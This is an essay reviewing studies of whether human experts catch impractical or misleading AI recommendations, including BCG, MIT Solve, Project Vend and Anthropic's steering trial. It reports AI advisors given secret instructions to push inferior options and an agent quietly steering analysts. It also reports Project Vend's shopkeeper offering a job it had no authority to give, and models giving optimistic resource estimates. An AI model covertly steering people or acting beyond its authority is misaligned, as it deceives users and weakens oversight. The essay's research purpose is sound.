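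Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, looked for the cause inside two open models. They could detect with more than 88% accuracy whether the constraint was represented in the models' internal activity, yet the information often failed to affect the decision. Copying activity from another run into the failing one shifted one model's decision by 6.4 nats, a large change on a logarithmic scale of probability, but had almost no effect on the other model. No prompt they tried solved the problem, because every prompt made the models more cautious in general. Both papers concern common-sense constraints, so they provide only indirect evidence about how models handle a budget written in a brief.

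Models follow a limit more easily when it is written down, and in Peh and colleagues' small trial a model followed a written rule every time. But a model also has to estimate the resources its plan will use. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill in five models. In one of its simulations, which draws on real enterprise data, an AI agent buys and allocates warehouse stock over 24 weeks, using up money, time and storage space. The researchers recorded each run, then replayed it and asked the same model at each step how much more it would need, or whether its target was out of reach.

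Half of the targets were out of reach. A model that gave the same verdict on every target would score 33.3% on the researchers' scale. At the first step, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored 33.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 42%. All five models averaged between 61% and 67% over the whole run, as they saw how much they were using.

The models' estimates were also optimistic. In the warehouse and three other settings, including software repair, every model underestimated what it still needed more often than it overestimated. In runs that eventually failed, after using 60% of the budget, the models still predicted more than 70% of the time that success was possible.

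This test measures forecasting and does not show whether an agent would obey a spending cap. But it suggests that a retailer who asks for a plan under $150,000 may receive one whose stated cost is within the limit but whose real cost exceeds it. A reviewer who compares only the stated cost with the budget would approve that plan.

### Considerations the model leaves out

A plan can fit the budget and still neglect something the organisation cares about. Decision analysts usually list the organisation's objectives before comparing plans. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, published in the journal *Decision Analysis*, Simon and Siebert tested whether a language model could write such a list.

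The two researchers chose six decisions for which experts had already published objectives, ranging from how to evacuate large buildings to which early-stage drugs to develop, and asked GPT-4o mini to propose its own objectives for each. They scored the results from 1 to 7 on nine qualities, and at least one of each original paper's authors reviewed the scores.

Most of the individual objectives were sensible, with median scores of 6.25 for being understandable and 5 for being measurable. The lists as a whole were much weaker, with medians of 2.75 for completeness and 2 for concision. For building evacuation, the model produced 20 objectives but none about risks to rescuers or disruption to the building's normal operations. Ralph Keeney, who wrote the expert version, thought the model's lists were better than most individuals could create but unfit for a high-quality decision analysis.

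For each decision, one of two prompts told the model to leave out means objectives, which matter only because they help to achieve something else. A retailer, for example, may want short queues in order to keep customers. The model largely ignored the instruction. The same prompt also explained all nine qualities, but it improved only 15 of 54 scores and lowered six.

For two of the decisions, Simon and Siebert also gave the model an expert critique of its first attempt and advice on how to think up objectives. This made the lists shorter and much less repetitive, but completeness rose only from 3 to 4 in one case and fell from 5 to 4.5 in the other.

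GPT-4o mini is a small and now old model, although the researchers' checks with several larger models of the time gave broadly similar results. The scoring also treats the experts' list as complete, so the model loses marks for omitting their items and gains none for a good idea they missed. Listing objectives is a different task from recommending a plan, but an AI system that overlooks an objective may well recommend a plan that damages it, and a manager who checks the plan against the system's own list would not notice the problem.

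### Advice that follows fashion

Training data is another source of bad advice. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, use the word "trendslop" for a model's tendency to recommend popular management ideas instead of what suits a particular company. They tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, on business dilemmas with two options each. They ran 15,000 simulations, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*.

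The University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* lists the seven pairs of options:

- exploring new business or exploiting existing strengths
- centralising or decentralising
- short-term or long-term aims
- competing or collaborating
- radical or incremental change
- differentiation, which means offering something distinctive, or commodification, which means competing on low cost
- automating jobs or augmenting them, which means using AI to help workers instead of replacing them

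The researchers also varied the wording of the prompt and the company, for example from a start-up to a conglomerate. Tailored advice should have varied too, but the models mostly favoured the same options, among them differentiation, augmentation and long-term aims. Their answers differed noticeably only on whether to explore or exploit, where ChatGPT tended to favour exploring and some others did not.

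Romasanta and colleagues report that more information about the company had a limited effect on the models' recommendations. The newsletter Weekly AI Marketing Brief puts the shift at about 11%. If that means 11 percentage points, a model that recommended differentiation to 95 of 100 companies would still recommend it to 84 after learning their details.

One objection is that neither option in these pairs is correct. Some companies have succeeded through low prices and others through distinctive products, but the model has to pick one. Forced choices can also produce patterns that mean very little. *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, a self-published test of 42 models, asked them to choose between two meaningless labels and found that the order of the labels, their wording and the surrounding text affected the answers.

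This objection would be decisive if the researchers had marked individual answers as wrong, but their main evidence is that the answers hardly changed when the company changed. The paired car-wash questions use the same logic. The preferences also mostly stayed the same when the wording changed, so the phrasing of a single prompt cannot explain them.

A weaker form of the objection still holds, because an unchanging answer is a fault only if the company's details should have changed it. Knowing that a company is a start-up may not settle whether it should compete on price. Human consultants who read the same management books might give equally uniform advice, so a comparison with them would help. The evidence is most convincing when a company's circumstances leave almost no choice. For example, a company that will run out of cash in three months cannot carry out a five-year plan. According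 to the university's summary, the models' advice favoured the long term even for companies whose survival might depend on quick action.

Another experiment suggests that the right details can matter more. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes a test in which Cody Collier asked 65 models everyday questions. When he asked where to invest $10,000, 98% of the answers that named something recommended an index fund. Telling the models to avoid the obvious answer only moved them to the same second choice, but specific details about the person's situation did change the advice. This is one person's work on mostly personal questions. It may still be compatible with the trendslop result, because a detail like "our till contract forbids outside software until next year" rules out far more plans than "we are a conglomerate" does.

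When the researchers did not force a choice, the models often recommended both options at once, such as differentiating and cutting costs. This may be the more serious problem for an organisation with a tight budget. If the retailer can afford better products or lower prices but not both, a plan for both is impractical even though each half is reasonable.

Fashionable advice can be practical, since a strategy may be popular because it often works. Romasanta and colleagues attribute the models' preferences to their training text, in which words such as "augmentation" have pleasant associations and "commoditization" does not. This explanation is plausible, but recording the models' choices does not test it. The risk for human review is that a manager who has read the same articles may find the advice sensible for the same reason the model produced it.

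### A shop that sold at a loss

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic tested a model's business decisions with real money by having Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a mini-fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout, according to *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026).

The shop lost money. The model handed out discounts indiscriminately, gave away too many items and quoted low prices for new products without checking them properly. Employees also talked it into selling goods at a substantial loss, notably tungsten cubes.

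In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the company switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also gave the model a constant view of what it had paid for its stock and a web browser for comparing suppliers, and told it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Prices rose, the model quoted longer and more realistic delivery times, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic considers the required checks among the most effective changes. But it changed the model, tools and instructions in the same phase, so it is unclear from the results how much each contributed.

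Anthropic also added a second AI agent as the shop's chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. Foss warns that the same problem can arise when several departments consult one system.

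People noticed some faults that both agents missed. An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts. The shopkeeper also responded to reports of theft by offering an employee a security job at $10 an hour. A colleague explained that the shopkeeper had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's legal minimum.

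These are real cases of people catching impractical business decisions, but we can't calculate a catch rate from them because nobody knows how many bad decisions went unnoticed. Anthropic's employees were also unusual customers, since many were trying to trick the shopkeeper. This made its decisions worse than they might have been in an ordinary shop, but probably also meant more people were watching for mistakes.

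### What better models could fix

Most of these results come from models that developers have since replaced, and some of the faults should become rarer. A common argument is that better models will break fewer stated constraints but cannot know unstated ones. The first claim is plausible, because comparing a plan with a written budget is a matter of reading and arithmetic, and Project Vend became profitable once the model had access to its costs and had to check its prices.

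The second half needs to distinguish public facts from facts that only the organisation knows. Nobody told the shopkeeper about the Onion Futures Act or California's minimum wage, but both are public, and a better model could raise them unprompted. Similarly, in Simon and Siebert's study, GPT-4o mini's lists for energy decisions in a defence department scored 6 and 5.5 out of 7 for completeness, far above most of its other scores. The researchers suggest that the model did well because the experts had taken their objectives from public documents.

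The till contract is private, but a better model could still reduce the damage by asking about constraints, searching the company's contracts or stating that its plan assumes the tills can accept new software. The argument that models cannot know unstated constraints therefore applies only to facts they cannot access. An AI agent with access to the retailer's files could find the till contract, but it would miss a supplier's verbal warning that the contract will not be renewed unless somebody had written the warning down.

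More capable models may still favor fashionable strategies. *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a 2026 working paper, tested several families of models on experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. Advanced large models often gave rational answers on tasks about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, but on tasks about preferences, models' answers became more like people's as the models became more advanced. Choosing between differentiation and low prices involves both beliefs and preferences, so the paper does not predict whether greater capability will remove trendslop, but it gives a reason not to assume that it will.

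If models improve in this uneven way, the retailer's reviewers will see fewer plans that exceed a written budget. A larger share of the remaining faults will involve unrecorded facts or costs that nobody can yet observe.

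## How much expert review catches when it has been tested

A direct test of expert review would give subject-matter experts a mix of workable and impractical recommendations for an organisation they know well, and count how many of each they rejected. Each experiment described here lacks part of that design. In some, experts wrote a recommendation with an AI system's help instead of reviewing a finished one. In others, the AI system's mistakes had little to do with practicality, or neither of the options experts chose between was a mistake. But the experiments show how readily professionals depart from AI advice, and some show whether they do so when the advice is wrong.

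### A business case built to mislead the AI system

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026, *Organization Science*) reports a 2023 experiment on working with GPT-4, the most capable model then available. The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a large management consultancy.

About half of the consultants worked on a case in which they had to tell a clothing company's chief executive which of its brands had the most potential for growth and suggest how to improve that brand. They received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with people inside the company. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed how to read it.

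BCG staff and the researchers built the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. They tested and revised it several times, until the model reached the wrong conclusion even when it had both the spreadsheet and the interviews. A consultant who read the interviews carefully could still find the right brand.

The researchers randomly divided the consultants into three groups. One worked without AI, one used GPT-4, and one used GPT-4 after receiving videos and documents on how to prompt it. Graders who did not know the right answer then scored how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was.

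| Group | Consultants | Chose the right brand | Average time | Coherence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 129 | 84% | 38 minutes | 5.86 |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 71% | 31 minutes | 6.90 |
| GPT-4 and prompting overview | 125 | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.33 |

Across the two groups with AI, consultants chose the wrong brand 35% of the time, compared with 16% in the group without it. If 84% of the consultants with AI would also have been right on their own, GPT-4 led a net of about 23 of every 100 who would otherwise have chosen correctly to the wrong brand.

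The catch rate in these results is probably below 65%. The 65% of consultants who chose the right brand with AI must have ended up disagreeing with GPT-4's usual answer, but some may have settled on a brand before asking GPT-4, or received a different answer because they worded the question differently. Those consultants would not have caught a mistake. The 65% also needs comparing with 84%, the share who got the case right without AI, instead of 100%.

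The case gives no false rejection rate, because GPT-4's usual answer to it was wrong. The other half of the consultants worked on 18 product-development tasks that suited GPT-4, such as proposing and marketing a new shoe. On these, the average quality score rose from 4.38 without AI to 5.68 with it, and to 5.86 with the prompting overview. Following the model was therefore a good policy on these tasks but a bad one on the case. Different consultants did the two sets of work, so the experiment cannot show whether the same person would trust GPT-4 on the shoe tasks and doubt it on the brand case, as a good reviewer must.

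The prompting overview seems to have helped consultants on the shoe task but hurt them on the brand case. The 11-point gap between the two AI groups on the brand case is significant only at the 10% level, so it could be due to chance. Still, the results give no evidence that teaching the consultants to use GPT-4 made them better at noticing its mistakes.

The consultants who used GPT-4 also finished sooner. They may have spent less time on the interviews, which contained the decisive details, but the shorter time alone does not prove this. Low stakes probably do not explain the errors, because BCG tied performance to recognition that affected bonuses. The bottom 5% lost this recognition, and BCG told supervisors which consultants had finished in the top 20%.

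Developers have long since replaced GPT-4, and a current model might well interpret the interviews correctly. Fewer errors would then reach reviewers, but that alone would not make reviewers better at noticing the rest.

For the retailer, the closest equivalent is a till contract mentioned in a file attached to the brief. The AI system receives the file but gives the contract too little weight. The marketing manager can find the problem by reading the same file, without any private information.

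The scoring was also a weak measure of practicality. An answer counted as correct if it named the right brand, whether or not the company could afford the improvements the consultant suggested, so a consultant could have proposed 30 new shops for a company with money for three and still received full marks.

### What good arguments do to a reviewer

An impractical recommendation is dangerous partly because it is well argued, so the coherence scores are as relevant as the wrong answers. Business students and BCG consultants who had not taken part in the study gave higher coherence scores to recommendations written with AI, whether the recommended brand was right or wrong.

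In the detailed results, right answers written without AI averaged 5.95 and wrong ones 5.33, so a reader could have taken good writing as a weak sign of good analysis. Wrong answers written with AI scored roughly 6.8 to 7.1, after adjusting for differences between the consultants, which is higher than right answers written without it. A director at the retailer who compared two proposals by how well they were argued would therefore tend to choose a wrong one written with AI over a right one written without it.

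However, the graders scored the writing and did not have to decide whether to approve anything. In a second experiment, reported in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied approval decisions. They worked with MIT Solve, a platform that holds annual competitions for entrepreneurs with a social purpose. They recruited 228 evaluators to decide which of 48 real proposals for a 2024 competition on health equity were good enough to reach the next round.

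Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: no AI assistance, GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, and that recommendation with GPT-4's written reasons. The researchers assigned the conditions and proposals at random.

Here, unlike at the retailer, people wrote the proposals and GPT-4 criticised them, so evaluators had to notice when GPT-4 was too harsh as well as when it was too lenient. Evaluators were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal when they had either kind of AI assistance.

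When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on a subjective criterion, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 points more often if they saw its written reasons. When the criterion was objective, seeing the reasons made no significant difference. The researchers give novelty and aesthetic appeal as examples of subjective criteria, and technical feasibility and market size as examples of objective ones.

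This is mildly encouraging for the retailer, since whether a programme exceeds a budget limit of 150,000 dollars is an objective matter. Evaluators who clicked more while considering an objective reason for failure were also more likely to overrule GPT-4. They may have been checking its claim, or they may have already decided to disagree and wanted evidence. But many practical faults are partly subjective, such as whether cashiers will bother to offer the programme.

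A newer version of the work compares the evaluators' decisions with those of four experts. According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a post by the technology consultancy Okoone, evaluators agreed with GPT-4's recommendations 54% of the time when they had not seen them and about 75% of the time when they had. Seeing the recommendations therefore removed nearly half of the disagreements (21 of 46 percentage points).

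It was good that some of those disagreements disappeared. According to the summary of the experiment in *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), evaluators made better decisions when they saw GPT-4's recommendations without reasons than when they had no AI. The same recommendations with reasons did not improve decisions over having no AI, although evaluators followed them more often overall.

Okoone traces the lost benefit mainly to cases where GPT-4 argued for rejection. GPT-4's reasons made evaluators reject more of the proposals the four experts thought weak, but also substantially more of those the experts wanted to advance. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* also reports signs that written reasons may lead people to reject unconventional proposals with high potential (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025).

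At the retailer, though, the AI system recommends taking action. The MIT Solve researchers link their result to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good news. Rejection is also attractive because it commits nobody to anything. In the earlier version of the study, reasons had no additional effect when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal. A persuasive case for a loyalty programme may therefore influence a manager less than an equally persuasive case against one. The experiment is good evidence that written reasons can make review worse, but it does little to show that they make people approve bad plans.

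The benchmark consists of four people's opinions, so an evaluator who noticed a practical problem that all four had missed would count as mistaken. Nobody carried out the 48 proposals to see which would work.

People also seem to notice fewer errors when the AI system's suggestions are nearly right. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), participants used AI suggestions to report illegal online content under a European law. Wrong suggestions made them less accurate at identifying the relevant legal provision. Near misses reduced accuracy the most, and suggestions that were plainly out of scope reduced it the least. The 120,000-dollar loyalty programme is a near miss because its only flaw is that the tills cannot run it. If the pattern carries over to business plans, a test that uses obvious mistakes will overstate how well reviewers catch errors.

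### Following the AI system when neither option is wrong

The consultants and the MIT Solve evaluators could be right or wrong, at least by somebody's standard, but the analysts in the experiment that prompted Foss's essay made choices that had no right answer. In that experiment, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistical study of what causes what, to work with an AI agent on an invented case. Anthropic published the trial in October 2026 as *Who's Aligned to Whom?*

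The case was about an agricultural cooperative that subsidised an advice service for farms. The analysts had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend extending it to every farm or ending it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, the cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%.

The analysts made four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity and which statistical technique to use. Each decision had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. Its instructions were to argue honestly, not alter the data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know that the agent had an assigned preference.

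The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent, the figure would have been about 50%, because the coin flip was independent of their own views. An analyst was therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

The 86% measures deference, not missed errors. An analyst who accepted a sound method after hearing a good argument for it may have behaved sensibly. The figure doesn't imply a catch rate of 14%, because analysts might have rejected a bad option far more often.

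The result is more worrying for analysts who had already made up their minds. When the agent disagreed with them, they changed sides 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. A marketing manager who doubts the loyalty programme might be swayed in the same way. A doubt based on a signed contract should be harder to argue away than a preference between two statistical methods, but the trial did not test doubts of that kind.

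More often, on 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its view before the analysts had taken a position. On 39%, the analysts neither took a position of their own nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend extending or ending the service when the agent favoured that choice, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). With only 50 analysts, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, so this is weak evidence that they made the final decision independently of the agent.

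Preferences about method could also influence the agent's recommendations indirectly. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the agent's four assigned preferences on method alone predicted 82% of its final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The same could happen at the retailer, where the case for a loyalty programme may depend on whether a "returning customer" is someone who comes back within a month or within a year. A director who reads only the conclusion will not notice that the AI system chose the definition.

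One of the trial's less prominent results is more relevant to practicality. The researchers checked whether the agent could lead analysts to make recommendations that conflicted with their own estimates. For example, an analyst might recommend extending the service after estimating a gain well below the board's requirement, which is much like approving a 400,000-dollar programme on a 150,000-dollar budget. The agent's preference raised the rate of such mismatches by an estimated 23 points, but this estimate was also too uncertain to rule out chance (p = 0.110).

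#### How the analysts explained their choices

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. But when they justified their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had given them, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Nobody suspected that someone had assigned the agent its views. KIberblick reports that analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident as the rest.

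Companies often ask reviewers to explain their approvals in writing, partly to make sure they have thought about them. These results suggest that a fluent justification is poor evidence that the reviewer checked the proposal independently. The retailer's marketing manager could write a convincing paragraph in favour of the programme by recalling what the proposal said, and sincerely believe the opinion was their own.

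#### Fewer serious flaws

The agent also helped the analysts a lot. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without it had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The gap is very large, though some of it may reflect other differences between the two groups.

This is the opposite of what happened at BCG, where using AI more than doubled the rate of wrong answers. The two results are compatible because the BCG team chose a case that GPT-4 got wrong, while the agent in the later trial, running on Claude Opus 4.8, was good at the technical work and argued only for defensible options. Professionals who mostly go along with an AI system will do well when it is right and badly when it is wrong, so their results are better evidence of how good the system is than of how well they can check it.

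Software is also increasingly able to find flaws in method and code by itself. An analysis without such flaws can still recommend an advice service that the cooperative has too few advisers to provide.

#### The same choices every time

KIberblick also reports that when the agent had no assigned preferences, it chose the same five options, four on method and one for the final recommendation, in 91% of runs. Choosing by coin flip would produce any particular set of five in about 3% of runs.

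An ordinary agent may therefore steer all its users in the same direction, even when nobody has told it to. Without AI, ten analysts at ten companies would probably make different defensible choices, and some would notice a problem that others missed. If all ten follow the same agent, they may all miss it. The finding also lends some support to Foss's worry about departments that all rely on one system.

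The trial has several limits, most of which its researchers acknowledge. They told the agent to take sides, which may have made it more insistent than usual. They used a single task with artificial data, and registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Nearly a third of the analysts had two years' experience or less in such work.

For the retailer, the trial's most important limit is that the analysts knew their methods well but were new to agriculture and had no private information about the cooperative. People who think experts catch bad advice through local knowledge can fairly object that the trial did not test this.

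### Whether expertise helps

If expert review works because of expertise, reviewers with more expertise should catch more problems. The evidence is mixed, partly because each study used a different measure of expertise.

At BCG, consultants with less time at the firm were about 12 percentage points less likely to choose the right brand, and those who had solved an earlier case without AI were about 11 points more likely to do so. These figures combine consultants who used GPT-4 with those who did not, so they show that stronger consultants did better on a hard case, but not whether they were less likely to be misled by GPT-4's mistake.

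In the MIT Solve experiment, 72 of the 228 evaluators were experts, and the AI system influenced them about as much as it influenced the rest. However, the researchers counted anyone who was an MIT Solve employee, financial sponsor or reviewer as an expert, so the experts may have included sponsors who knew very little about clinics.

Similarly, in Anthropic's trial, neither research experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. But the trial had just 50 people, so it could have detected only a fairly large difference.

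The contrary evidence comes from a smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026), in which 20 professionals used an AI agent to work on a data-science test that a major US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and finished less of the test as a result.

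The participants thought aloud as they worked, which may have made them more careful than usual. With 20 people, the study is better evidence of how experts check than of how many errors they find. It also shows how much effort checking takes. If the retailer expects the marketing manager to approve ten plans a day, it is encouraging the behaviour that produced the invalid solutions.

Expertise may help when there is something definite to check, which would reconcile these results. The experts who took the data-science test could see that an analysis was invalid, but Anthropic's analysts were choosing between two valid methods, so skill could not show that either was wrong. If so, an expert would be better at finding a plan that breaks a known limit than at resisting a doubtful forecast. This is a guess based on comparing different people doing different tasks, and none of the studies was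 designed to test it.

A field experiment in Kenya comes closer to real business than any of these. Otis and colleagues gave small-scale entrepreneurs access to advice from generative AI. According to Dell'Acqua and colleagues' summary, high performers benefited from the advice, while low performers tended to do worse when they followed it.

The entrepreneurs knew their customers and lost their own money if a suggestion failed. One explanation for the results is that the better entrepreneurs recognised which suggestions would work for them and ignored the rest. If so, the study supports the idea that local knowledge protects people from impractical advice.

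But better entrepreneurs may also have asked better questions, or had enough cash to carry out advice that would have ruined a weaker business. A suggestion to hold more stock, for example, might be practical for one shop but impossible for another. Business results alone therefore can't show whether entrepreneurs judged the advice well or were just in a better position to use it. Unlike the retailer's reviewer, the entrepreneurs also had no colleague's proposal to approve and no director to please.

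### How the results fit with earlier research

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Lane and colleagues cite the meta-analysis for the more favorable view that combining AI with human expertise typically improves performance when a task has right answers.

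The retailer's expert is an example of this, because the expert's review lowered the share of correct decisions from 90% to 82.5%. But many experiments measure accuracy, which doesn't reflect how much each kind of mistake costs.

The meta-analysis also found that combining humans and AI tended to reduce performance on tasks that involved making a decision, and worked better on tasks that involved creating something. The BCG experiment fits this pattern, with large gains on the shoe tasks and a loss on the choice of brand.

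The BCG result doesn't fit well with another of the findings, that combining people with an AI system tended to improve performance when the people were better than the system alone and to reduce it when the system was better. The BCG consultants were far better than GPT-4 at the brand case, since 84% of them solved it on their own and the researchers had designed it so that GPT-4 would fail. Yet the consultants did worse with GPT-4. The finding is an average over many experiments, so it allows for exceptions, and a case designed to make the AI system fail is likely to be one.

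This exception should matter more to the retailer than the average does, because a person may know better than the AI system when a recommendation is impractical. If people usually benefit from AI when they know more than it does, experts should often catch such recommendations. But the consultants' results show that AI can also steer experts away from an answer that most of them would have found alone.

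The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, so many of them used older prediction software that gave reviewers little more than a label or a score. A language model can also give a long explanation, and the MIT Solve results suggest that such explanations change how people respond.

### Tests that come closer to practicality

Two other experiments involve faults more like a broken budget, though neither tested experts reviewing business plans. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a study by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The researchers gave 233 people everyday decisions with four options each, such as which fitness tracker to buy. One option was best given the constraints in the scenario, and the others had recognisable faults, such as tying the buyer to a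 subscription.

Participants rated options, consulted an AI advisor and rated the options again. Some advisors had secret instructions to promote an inferior option. Compared with a neutral advisor, these advisors multiplied the odds that people would prefer the inferior option by roughly five to eight. In the financial scenarios, the shift was as large as 38 percentage points.

Most participants did not seem to realise that the advice was bad. In the financial scenarios, 87% of those whose advisor had a secret instruction found it helpful, as did 79% of those whose advisor also used established persuasion techniques, compared with 97.5% of those with a neutral advisor. Asking managers whether they find an AI system useful would therefore tell a company little about whether the system's recommendations suit it.

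The participants could check the options against the constraints in the scenario, just as the retailer's manager can check a recommendation against the budget. But they were ordinary people making consumer choices, and the AI advisor was trying to mislead them. An AI system that recommends an unaffordable loyalty programme usually isn't trying to mislead anyone. Its mistakes may be easier to notice because it isn't trying to hide them, or harder to notice because it shows no sign of bad faith.

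The second study, *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), examined 280 runs of AI systems that carry out social-science research. In one arm, a lead researcher could refuse to approve the result. Three economists or quantitative social scientists then assessed the output without knowing which version of the system had produced it. They judged whether the research was feasible, whether its method could support its conclusion, and whether the output was consistent.

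The study counted a run as a failure if the approved output had a critical defect in any of the three. If the lead researcher refused approval because of a design flaw, the run counted as a success for oversight. This measure is close to a catch rate that includes feasibility, and the retailer could adopt much of the study's method. But the retailer would also need a false rejection rate, since a lead researcher who found some flaw in every run would get a perfect score.

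None of these experiments gave experts a business recommendation that broke a budget or capacity limit and counted how many noticed. The BCG case comes closest, because professionals had both a misleading answer from an AI system and the facts that contradicted it. But its 65% figure comes from one case, one old model and a mistake about which brand to choose. Using it to predict that experts would catch 13 of the retailer's 20 impractical recommendations would be little better than guessing.

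Researchers could quite easily test a stated constraint by giving reviewers a budget and a plan that exceeds it. An unstated constraint is much harder to test, because researchers who invent a company must also invent what its staff know, then teach it to participants without drawing attention to it. They might include the till contract in a long briefing and ask for a review of the loyalty programme a week later, but that would test whether people remember a fact they read once rather than a contract they negotiated.

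The retailer could avoid this problem by using its own staff and contracts, but it would need a large test. If it planted 20 impractical recommendations and the reviewer caught 12, the observed catch rate would be 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. With 200 planted recommendations and 120 catches, the range would narrow to about 53% to 67%. Few companies have 200 believable but impractical recommendations, and a reviewer who kept seeing them would soon start looking for them.

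## Whether experts can judge feasibility before anything is carried out

A retailer that tests an expert by including impractical recommendations in their work has to know beforehand that those recommendations are impractical. This is easy to tell when a plan exceeds the budget or breaches the till contract, but much harder when a loyalty programme fits every known limit and then fails because cashiers don't ask customers to sign up. A reviewer who approves such a plan has not been careless if nobody can see the fault on paper.

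A fair test needs people to carry out plans whatever the experts thought of them, which companies rarely do.

### Research ideas on paper and in practice

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) ran such a test on research ideas in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. The ideas were new ways of prompting language models, for example to reduce bias or improve mathematical reasoning. Researchers in the field had written some of them, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the rest. In an earlier study, experts scored such ideas from written proposals without knowing which were AI-generated. According to the summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), they rated the AI ideas as more novel (5.64 against 4.84) and only slightly less feasible, and the difference in feasibility was not statistically significant.

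Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. Participants named their preferred topics, and 24 of them randomly received an AI idea and 19 a human one, without being told the source. They had three months, and spent 103 hours on average running experiments and writing a short paper. They could adjust details such as the choice of data, but not the method. Finally, 58 expert reviewers scored the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

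| Score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by 1.05 points for novelty, 1.76 for excitement, 1.88 for effectiveness and 1.98 overall. The human ideas' scores changed little, except for the overall score, which fell by 0.63. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on all four measures. They had been higher than the human ideas' scores on every measure before the ideas were carried out and were lower on every measure afterward, although with only 43 projects this final difference could be due to chance. Poor workmanship is unlikely to explain the larger drop, since reviewers gave both sets of projects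 almost identical marks for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

If every AI proposal did worse than forecast by the same amount, a retailer could correct for this by lowering all their scores equally. But to reject the right ones, its expert must be able to tell which will do worst, and the results are discouraging even for human ideas. Reviewers forecast the average effectiveness of the human ideas almost exactly, but the correlation between their forecasts for individual ideas and the later scores was only 0.02, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. For AI ideas it was 0.17. The AI ideas that looked most exciting on paper tended to become less exciting projects (a correlation of −0.32).

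Correlations from so few ideas are imprecise. The true correlation for the AI ideas' effectiveness could plausibly be from about −0.25 to 0.54, so the reviewers may have had some skill that the study was too small to detect.

### What the reviewers missed

When reviewers had only the written idea, they often assumed the method would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but called the outcome "pretty hard to predict". Once there were results, nearly every reviewer considered them. One such result was that a technique meant to make a model more empathetic was not much better than a basic prompt for empathy.

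Reviewers could not have known that result from the proposal. But reviewers of the finished projects also raised problems that careful readers might have spotted earlier, such as missing comparisons with established methods, unsuitable measures and high computing costs. Reviews of the proposals had rarely mentioned these problems.

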